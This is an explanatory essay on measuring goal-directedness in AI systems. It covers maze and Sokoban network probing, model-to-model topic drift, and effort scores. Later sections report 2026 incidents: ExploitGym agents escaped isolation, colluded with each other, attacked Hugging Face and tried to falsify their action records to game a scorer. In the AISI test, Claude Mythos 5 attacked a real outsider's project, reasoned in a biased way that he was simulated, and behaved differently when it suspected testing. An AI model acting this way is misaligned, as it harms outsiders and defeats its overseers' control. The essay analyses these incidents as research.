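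About halfway through the network's calculations, its state consists of 128 *channels*, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. In 11 of them, high numbers mark the position of the cheese. When the researchers replaced these channels with copies from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes. Copies from a different maze with the cheese in the same place changed it in only 11 per cent. The channels therefore carry mainly, but not only, the position of the cheese.

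The researchers then set a single number in one channel to 5.5 and left the other 32,767 unchanged. The network often went to the corresponding part of the maze, which was empty, instead of to the real cheese. This is a clear case of a separate signal that can be wrong, like the noisy decoy that draws a torpedo away from a ship. It is also an unusually direct demonstration of retargetability, since a tiny change inside the system can redirect it.

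But the edits gave only partial control. Mini and colleagues measured the average probability of each move along the direct route to a chosen square. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the mean was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. If every move on a ten-move route had these probabilities, the network would follow the whole route only about 1.3 or 2.6 per cent of the time. The network was hardest to steer to squares far from the path to the top right-hand corner. Moving the actual cheese worked better than any of the edits, which suggests that other parts of the network also track the cheese's location.

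Another edit worked in only one direction. The researchers calculated how the presence of cheese changes the network's internal numbers. When they subtracted this difference, the network tended to ignore the cheese, but adding the difference did not make it seek cheese more. If a single internal quantity controlled how strongly the network pursued cheese, one would expect both changes to work.

These experiments locate the signal for the cheese, but they don't show how the network gets from that signal to a route. The mazes have no loops, so there is only one direct route to the cheese from any square, and it may start by leading away from the cheese. The 2010 oil droplet also followed routes like this, because chemicals had already spread around the walls. Information about the cheese could similarly spread along the corridors inside the maze network, since each of its 15 convolutional layers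 combines numbers from neighbouring positions. The network could instead have learned a large collection of local rules. Deciding between these possibilities would require finding the route itself inside a network.

### Reading a plan for pushing boxes

Researchers have done this for Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid with walls. The player can push boxes but not pull them, so a single bad push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. The player also has to stand on the left of a box to push it right, so nearly every solution includes detours.

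In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues asked whether a puzzle-solving network had learned to plan, although nobody had given it a model of the game or a planning procedure. Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced this type of network in 2019. Its internal memory is laid out like the puzzle's grid, and it updates that memory three times before each move. By Bush, Chung and colleagues' definition, an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

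Their main tool was the *linear probe*, a weighted sum of a network's internal numbers that researchers train to predict some fact. For each square, one set of probes predicted the direction in which the network would next push a box off that square, if it ever would, and another set predicted the same for the player's movements. The probes predicted far better than similar ones that were given only the puzzle. When the predictions were drawn as arrows on the grid, they usually formed connected paths from the boxes to the targets before the network had made the moves.

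A probe can pick up information that the network doesn't use, so Bush and colleagues also changed the plans. They designed puzzles with a short route and a long one, and used rotations and reflections to make 200 puzzles for the player's route and 200 for a box's route. The network normally took the short route. They added numbers to its memory that, according to the probes, meant "never" on the short route and pointed toward the long one. They counted a success only if the network then solved the whole puzzle by the long route. Depending on the layer they edited, it did so in 90 to 99 per cent of the player puzzles and 56 to 81 per cent of the box puzzles. Random changes of about the same size succeeded in 4 to 34 per cent.

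The evidence that the network evaluates its plans consists mostly of examples. In some, the arrows first follow an obvious route that turns out to be blocked, then disappear and form again along a longer one. In others, walls appear or vanish during the game and the plan changes in response. This closely resembles James's description of Romeo, and here the change of route is visible before anything moves. When Bush and colleagues made the network wait for five steps at the start, its plans also became better predictions of its later actions. Networks began to benefit from waiting at about the stage of training when their plans became readable.

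In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied a similar network on standard difficult puzzles. Their probe predicted more than 90 per cent of box moves 50 steps in advance. When they tried to redirect a box, the network pushed it in the chosen direction about half the time. In 82.5 per cent of cases, at least one of the three alternative directions worked. Attempts to redirect a box often failed when the change would have jammed it against a wall. When the researchers stopped forcing a bad plan on the network, it usually formed a better one and followed that. The network thus persisted after its plan was disturbed, whereas the pushes that test a marble disturb only its position.

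In some puzzles the network also moves the player in a circle, returning to the same square without touching a box, even though each step slightly reduces its reward. This usually happens within the first few moves. The network's plans were worse at the start of these cycles than at comparable moments elsewhere, and they improved faster during the cycles. Making the network wait for six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early cycles. When Taufeeque and colleagues trained new versions that could stand still for a smaller penalty, standing still replaced much of the circling.

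The researchers call the network's pacing deliberate. The experiments are good evidence that training favoured pacing because it gave the network more time to calculate. Extra time is therefore the selected effect of the pacing, in the sense used for the bacterium's receptors. The experiments do not show that the network represents a need for time or pursues it, because a simple habit of circling whenever the plan is incomplete would produce the same results.

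### Does the network search?

Taufeeque and colleagues distinguished having a plan from searching for one. They defined search as producing several whole or partial plans, evaluating their outcomes and choosing the plan with the highest value. They could not find a value for each plan inside the network, and its thinking time did not match the work that a standard search program needed for the same puzzle. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search in this sense.

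A year later, the same group found that they could read the plan without probes (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*). Certain channels each stand for one direction, and a high number at a square means that a box there will go that way. Removing the stored contents of the 59 channels that carry the plan cut the network's success rate by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5 per cent, compared with 41.3 per cent for a random 37 of the plan channels.

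The network starts its plan by marking squares next to the boxes and the targets. Its connections then extend these marks one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, with a preference for continuing straight ahead. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which travel back along a path and erase it so that another can form. If two routes leave the same square in different directions, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains. When the researchers cut the connections that cause this suppression, both routes stayed active.

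This resembles Lee's maze algorithm and the spreading acid that guided the oil droplet, except that the network builds its map internally and rebuilds it as the puzzle changes. Editing that map changes what the network does for the rest of the puzzle, whereas a false signal in the water would send a droplet down one wrong route.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that this network is a learned optimizer that acts in an environment. It produces and discards alternative routes, which most people would call searching. It is harder to say whether it explicitly represents an objective. The targets are marked in its memory, and the numbers along a path work somewhat like estimates of that path's value. But although training subtracted reward for every step, no number in the plan reflects a path's length. The network usually chooses short routes because their two ends meet sooner, and the researchers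 could exploit this to make it choose the longer of two paths. The preference for short routes thus comes from the way paths grow and is not represented as part of an objective.

On a strict reading of the 2019 definition, the network is only partly an optimizer. This seems to be a weakness of the definition more than of the evidence, as with the program that finds the best price by differentiating. Unlike a bottle cap, the network chooses pushes according to where they lead and goes around obstacles to reach an outcome it represents internally.

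The network can solve simple zigzag puzzles of up to 15 by 15 squares once the researchers replace its output stage, but it fails on larger ones however long it runs. Strengthening the connections that extend paths by a factor of 1.4 let it solve a 40 by 40 puzzle, so its paths apparently fade before they get long enough. Those connections also encode the rules of the game. If a push suddenly moved a box two squares instead of one, the trained network would presumably go on planning for one. It would then fail Kenton and colleagues' test of whether a system would adapt if its actions had different effects, even though it does well on detours.

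The architecture makes this easier to learn and see because its memory is laid out like the puzzle. The 2025 results held for four more networks trained from different random starting points. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in another type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man. They say it remains unknown whether a generic network can learn to plan in a generic environment.

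### A classifier for goals

The Sokoban probes depend on knowing what to look for, such as the direction of the next push. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to detect goal-directedness without knowing the goal. They compare two ways of producing a policy. One is to choose a policy at random, and the other is to place rewards at random and find a policy that is good at collecting them. If both ways are equally likely beforehand, and P is the probability that a given policy came from random rewards, its goal-directedness is

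G = P/(1 − P).

A policy with P = 0.8 therefore has a G of 4. Xu and Rivera trained classifiers to estimate P in 10,000 artificial worlds, each with ten states and four possible actions. In every state, at least one action left the system in that state. The most useful feature for estimating P was how often a policy took such an action.

If one action in four is to stay put, a random policy stays in 2.5 of the ten states on average. A policy for reaching a single rewarded state needs to stay only there, and only about a quarter of random policies stay in one state or none. But a marble in a bowl follows the same pattern. If the ten states are its positions, it moves toward the bottom from nine of them and stays at the tenth. That is exactly the best policy for a reward at the bottom. The method therefore has the same equilibrium problem, because no classifier given only the policy could tell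 the two apart.

Xu and Rivera also defined a version that compares *sparse* rewards, which only a few states give, with rewards spread over many states. Collecting sparse rewards should require looking further ahead. They applied this idea to Llama-2-7B, a language model made by Meta, and trained versions of it on mathematics problems. Some versions got feedback on only one *token* (a word or piece of a word) in each text, and others got it on every token. A classifier using the models' internal numbers distinguished the two kinds, and it still worked on models trained with a different set of problems. It placed models that got feedback on ten tokens between the two kinds.

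This shows that the amount of feedback a model receives leaves a recognisable trace inside it. The result is much weaker evidence about goals, because predicting one token in a text does not obviously take more foresight than predicting all of them. Rajcic and Søgaard observe that such methods start from examples of supposedly goal-directed systems and rely on the probe to generalise. If the examples differ mainly in how much feedback they received, the probe may learn to recognise only that difference.

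An observer can in principle identify an agent's goal from behaviour alone, but only under strong assumptions. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), the observer must see everything relevant and be able to design new environments, and the agent must always choose the best action and generalise perfectly. The maze network does not meet the conditions on the agent, since it sometimes goes for the cheese and sometimes for the corner. The 2026 paper therefore also probes the internals of language models for goal-relevant information, without first assuming a particular reward.

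## Language models that drift to one topic and language models that pursue a task

A language model is a neural network that continues a text one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of that text. If two copies of a model talk to each other, each copy's output becomes the other's input, and the conversation develops like any other dynamical system. In its system card for Claude Opus 4, a document describing tests of the new model, the AI company Anthropic reported in May 2025 that conversations between copies of the model nearly always went the same way.

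The researchers connected two copies of the model with only a minimal instruction, such as "You have complete freedom". In 90 to 100 per cent of conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by 30 turns most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or nearly empty messages. In a sample of 200 conversations, "consciousness" appeared in every one, about 96 times on average, "eternal" appeared in 199, and a single conversation contained the same spiral emoji 2,725 times.

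Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state and reported that nobody had intentionally trained the model to behave this way. The model also reached this state within 50 turns in about 13 per cent of conversations from automated safety tests that gave it particular tasks or roles, some of them harmful.

### A small bias, repeated

In *Claude Finds God*, an interview with Sam Bowman and Kyle Fish of Anthropic, the interviewer Jake Eaton describes the two copies as converging in some sort of feedback loop. In a toy model of such a loop, 1 per cent of the first message is spiritual, and each reply multiplies the ratio of spiritual to other content by 1.3. The spiritual share is only 6 per cent after 7 turns, but 96 per cent after 30. The conversation can therefore drift towards cosmic unity without either copy aiming at it, if each reply goes slightly further in that direction than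 the message it answers.

The factor of 1.3 is invented, but researchers could test the model's predictions. If somebody interrupts the conversation and brings the spiritual share down to 10 per cent, the share should climb back above 90 per cent within 17 turns. If only one of the two speakers amplifies the theme, the drift should take twice as long. This slower drift may be one reason conversations in the safety tests reached the state less often, although the tasks also pulled them in other directions.

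Later models drifted to other topics. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, an online summary of Anthropic's later experiments, gives the most common topic for each of several models, based on 200 conversations per model. It was consciousness for Claude Sonnet 4 (about 72 per cent of conversations), "performativity" for Claude Opus 4.6 (about 46 per cent) and the conversation itself for Claude Haiku 4.5 (about half). Consciousness was also the most common topic for Opus 4, but at only about 35 per cent, probably because a conversation can touch on consciousness without having it as its main topic. The direction of the drift must come from something that differs between the models, most likely their training, because if two models talking were enough to produce spiritual themes, the later models should have reached them too.

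### Is the drift an attractor?

A transcript only gets longer, so a conversation never returns to exactly the same state. As with the bead in syrup, we can call the drift an attractor only if we describe the state more coarsely, for example by the topic of the last few messages.

A model that repeatedly rewrites the same text, by contrast, can return to exactly the same state. If the text has a maximum length and the model always rewrites a given text in the same way, it must eventually produce a text it has produced before, because there are only finitely many texts within that limit. From then on it will repeat the same cycle forever. Any fixed rule for rewriting would do this, even one that shuffled letters, so a cycle alone is not a sign of a preference. A very short cycle, or one that many different texts led to, would be more informative. In practice, a text can also escape from a cycle,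 because models usually choose their words partly at random.

The evidence does not include conversations that were deliberately disturbed. An experimenter could insert a message about tax law at turn 20 and compare the topic at turn 40 with that of conversations left alone. If the copies returned to cosmic unity, the state would be an attractor in the full sense, but if they kept discussing tax, it would only be where conversations with one kind of opening tend to go. In the safety tests, 87 per cent of conversations did not reach the state within 50 turns, which suggests that the basin of attraction has limits.

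Even a large basin would not show that the model pursues the state. Anthropic's most useful evidence on this comes from a variation in which the copies could end the conversation whenever they liked. They ended it after about seven turns, when they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other but typically had not reached the spiritual stage. A system trying to reach that stage would have stayed, so the result counts against spiritual exchange being a goal of Opus 4. The toy model easily explains the result, because seven turns is too few for a small bias to build up.

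A detour test would be more decisive. Suppose one program will talk about consciousness with Opus 4 only after Opus 4 has solved ten dull arithmetic problems, and a second program offers a talk about gardening on the same terms. If Opus 4 solved the problems for the first program and gave up on the second, its behaviour would depend on which topic the work led to. The system card describes an experiment closer to this, though on another subject. Anthropic offered the model pairs of tasks and told it to do whichever it preferred. The model ranked 87.2 per cent of harmful tasks below doing nothing, compared with 7.9 per cent of beneficial ones. This is better evidence of a preference than the drift is, because the model chose between alternatives.

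### Effort compared with ability

When somebody gives a model a task, the goal is known in advance, and researchers can ask how fully the model uses its abilities to reach it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define a score for this:

GD = (R − R₀)/(R_c − R₀).

R is the model's average result on the task, R₀ is the average from acting at random, and R_c is the average the model would get if it fully used its abilities. A score of 1 means the model did as well as it could, and 0 means it did no better than chance. A weak model can therefore score 1 on a task it does badly. Maximum entropy goal-directedness would give the same model a low score, because its mistakes make its choices less predictable.

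In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure the blocks as often as it likes, but each measurement is typically off by about 10 per cent. If it measures an 8-centimetre block and a 9-centimetre block once each, it will get them in the wrong order about one time in five. If it averages nine measurements of each, it will do so less than 1 per cent of the time.

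Suppose the blocks are 8, 9 and 10 centimetres tall. The best two-block tower is 19 centimetres high, and a random pair averages 18. Everitt and colleagues estimated R_c by asking each model only to work out the height of a block, then simulating the towers it would build if it always measured that carefully. If the simulated towers average 18.9 centimetres and the model's real towers average 18.6, they are 0.9 and 0.6 centimetres above the random average, so the model's score is 0.6/0.9, or 0.67.

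Everitt and colleagues tested models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, using three to five blocks. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring height was only one step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure several times, then continued without doing so. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a given arrangement, but no better than the other models when it also had to work out which arrangement to build. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

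The models ranked in roughly the same order across four tasks. The order was also similar in a test of persistence, where a tower fell partway through and the model could rebuild it or give up. This suggests the score reflects something fairly stable about each model, not just the wording of one task.

A low score is evidence that a model doesn't use its full ability to pursue the goal it was given, but it doesn't show that the model pursues goals weakly in general. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may also have trained these models to give short answers and finish promptly, and a model that pursues brevity will take too few measurements. A high score doesn't separate goal pursuit from physical attractors, because a marble always does as much as it can. The definition excludes marbles because it applies only to agents that take a task as part of their input, so it measures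 effort in systems that already accept goals.

Those models are now old, and Everitt and colleagues left out models that reason at length before answering, because those models kept inventing the environment's responses. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* instead altered the agent's surroundings. The agent coped with changes that left a task equally difficult, which a habit tied to one layout would not have done. It also handled tasks that required reaching one goal in order to reach another. But irrelevant objects that looked like goals affected its behaviour, and it did worse on harder tasks. The failures on harder tasks could be due to a lack of ability, so they are poor evidence that the agent had no goal.

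### Agents with impossible tasks

By the summer of 2026, some agents were working on a single task for days. Here "agent" means a language model that uses software tools over many steps, though the word still has no standard definition, as Lassiter and Bent (2026) complain in *Defining AI Agents*. In July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a collection of cybersecurity tasks. Each agent had to retrieve a secret string, called a *flag*, by using one specified weakness in a program. An estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the programs turned out to be impossible to break into that way.

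Everitt and colleagues' score is undefined for an impossible task, because an agent using its full abilities does no better than one acting at random, and the formula becomes 0/0. But these agents were active. About 1,200 of them, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to establish why they did this. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research examined more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the reasoning that the agents wrote before acting.

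Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate any flag without doing the task, but they kept going. The simplest hypothesis, that they wanted the flags, doesn't explain this. They had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the automated scorer would check *how* they had got the flag. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so they could have passed by submitting what they had. Their later work makes sense only if their goal was a passing score and they were wrong about how to get one.

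The agents may have launched the attack to steal answers or to learn how the scorer worked. METR thinks the second motive was more important, because many of the agents were confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution, so there would have been no answer to steal. One of the main coordinators also hoped to find a link between Hugging Face and the programs that the agents were supposed to break into. It seemed to lose interest when other agents found none, as one would expect if the attack was a means to an end. However, its transcript stops soon afterwards, so it may have run out of resources instead.

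It is harder to tell whether each agent was pursuing only its own score. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempt but gave the others useful information, which seems to exclude pure self-interest if they still had a chance of succeeding. Agents that recruited volunteers often chose ones with little of their budget left, and sometimes argued that a volunteer had already spoiled its chances by seeing a calculated flag, so the volunteers may have had little to lose by helping. They may also have treated messages from other agents as instructions. One researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases.

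At least a fifth of the agents showed an interest in falsifying the records of their own actions, which would help deceive either the scorer or the people at OpenAI. In the cases METR saw, the agents' written reasoning always mentioned the scorer and never humans. The agents also did not seem interested in hiding this reasoning, which revealed their plans to anyone who read it. This counts against the hypothesis that they were hiding from people only if they expected people to read the reasoning. A scorer could have read it too, and one agent wrote that its thoughts might not be recorded.

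METR could study only what the agents had done and written, and it relied on AI for most of the reading. Its analysis agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, as were about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. METR found that the analysis agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, and it could not rule out that they sometimes lied. An investigator who wants to distinguish between two goals that fit the same behaviour would do better to change the circumstances and run the agent again.

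### Correcting the facts

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 in July 2026. The model was supposed to retrieve a flag from a simulated network, but it tried to get malicious code into a software project belonging to a real person unconnected to the test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, and its usual cyber safeguards were off. The model took actions beyond the limits of the test in 9 of 43 runs.

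Mythos 5 referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in August AISI was still unsure how far the model had believed this. The model might have been trying to get the flag within the rules but been wrong about who was real, or it might have been trying to get the flag whether or not it was attacking real people. If somebody told the model that the people were real, the attack should stop in the first case and continue in the second.

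*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI ran this experiment. When a long task fills up the text that a model can take in, the model writes a summary and continues from that. The researchers took such a summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and replaced misleading words such as "persona". They then inserted up to 16 clarifications indicating or stating that the project's owner was a real person outside the test and that the internet was real. The model resumed its work from the edited summary, while a simulator without internet access made up the responses to its actions. In separate runs, the researchers only asked the model about the owner and the limits of the test.

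When given about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would do harm and was out of bounds. Yet when given all 16, it continued the attack or prepared to in all 25 runs, which is strong evidence against an innocent mistake. If the clarifications had made it stop more than 11 per cent of the time, the chance of 25 such runs in a row would be less than 1 in 20.

The researchers then added a section headed DO NOT ATTACK to the summary, and the model kept pursuing the flag in only 3 of 25 runs. The results fit a model that pursues its task and usually respects an explicit prohibition but doesn't infer one from the facts. Because the prohibition was in the summary and not in the user's instructions, the three failures may overstate how often the model would ignore a direct order.

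Every replay began with an attack already under way, but a second experiment makes it unlikely that the model was just finishing what it had started. AISI created 100 new scenarios that each began after the model had supposedly failed to solve a challenge by ordinary means. Mythos 5 then tried to attack an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 in none. When Mythos 5 held back, it mostly mentioned practical obstacles in its reasoning, while some other models mostly mentioned harm or the limits of the task.

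Neither experiment suggests that harming people was a goal for Mythos 5. In both, the attack was a possible route to the flag after other routes had failed. One could test for such a goal by giving the model an easy, legitimate route to the flag and seeing whether it still attacked.

### Reasons that all point one way

When AISI asked whether the project's owner was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for answering no. In 90 per cent of its answers, it mentioned a file showing that the owner used an AI coding assistant, which is common among human programmers. In about a third, it argued that the challenge had to be solvable, so this route must be part of the challenge. In 12 per cent, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the world was artificial, although it really was 2026.

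Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid reasons that Mythos 5 gave, and every one supported the conclusion that the owner was simulated. A model that was merely confused should make mistakes in both directions. Mythos 5 also became more likely to answer that the owner was simulated the longer it worked, even with all 16 clarifications in its summary. Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the assigned task. A torpedo would behave similarly if its sensor reported whatever let it keep going straight.

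Biased reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because many runs contained no reasoning about harm. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 per cent of the transcripts with an attack mentioned possible harm to real people or systems. In its study of separate incidents, Anthropic likewise named two problems: biased reasoning and a reckless willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. Both are consistent with the same goal, but they need different remedies.

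All this evidence comes from what models did and wrote, so it cannot show whether any of them is a learned optimizer that searches for plans internally. It also depends on how the researchers worded their questions. Six of the seven models compared often said that an attack would harm a real person and yet attacked, but only three showed a clear mismatch when the researchers asked only whether the owner was real.

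### Models that suspect a test

A model that concludes its surroundings are fake may do things it would not do to real people, so the test may make it look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89 per cent of runs that the responses to its actions were fabricated. Its attack rate of 32 per cent is therefore weak evidence that it would attack real outsiders, though the attacks were still outside its instructions.

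A model that suspects it is being tested may behave well for that reason. Suppose we want to know whether a model respects limits in general or only when it thinks it is observed, and that a model which does so only when observed attacks in 60 per cent of the runs in which it suspects nothing. If such a model suspects a test in 2 per cent of runs, it has about a one in 7,000 chance of getting through ten runs without an attack, so ten clean runs would almost rule it out. If it suspects a test in 90 per cent of runs, the chance is 54 per cent, and ten clean runs are very weak evidence against it.

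The possibility of such a test came up in only 2 per cent of Mythos 5's runs, so its attacks are fairly good evidence. Later Claude models attacked far less, but the possibility came up much more often in their runs. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the drop in attacks came from better training or from awareness of the test. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they can't tell from their own results which explanation is right.

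They recommend counting bad behaviour as evidence even when a model writes that nothing is real. Mythos 5 wrote this about a real person, and OpenAI has found models describing their surroundings as simulated in 0.76 per cent of its internal traffic from ordinary use. Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Researchers could look only at runs in which a model voiced no suspicion, but a model may recognise a test without saying so.
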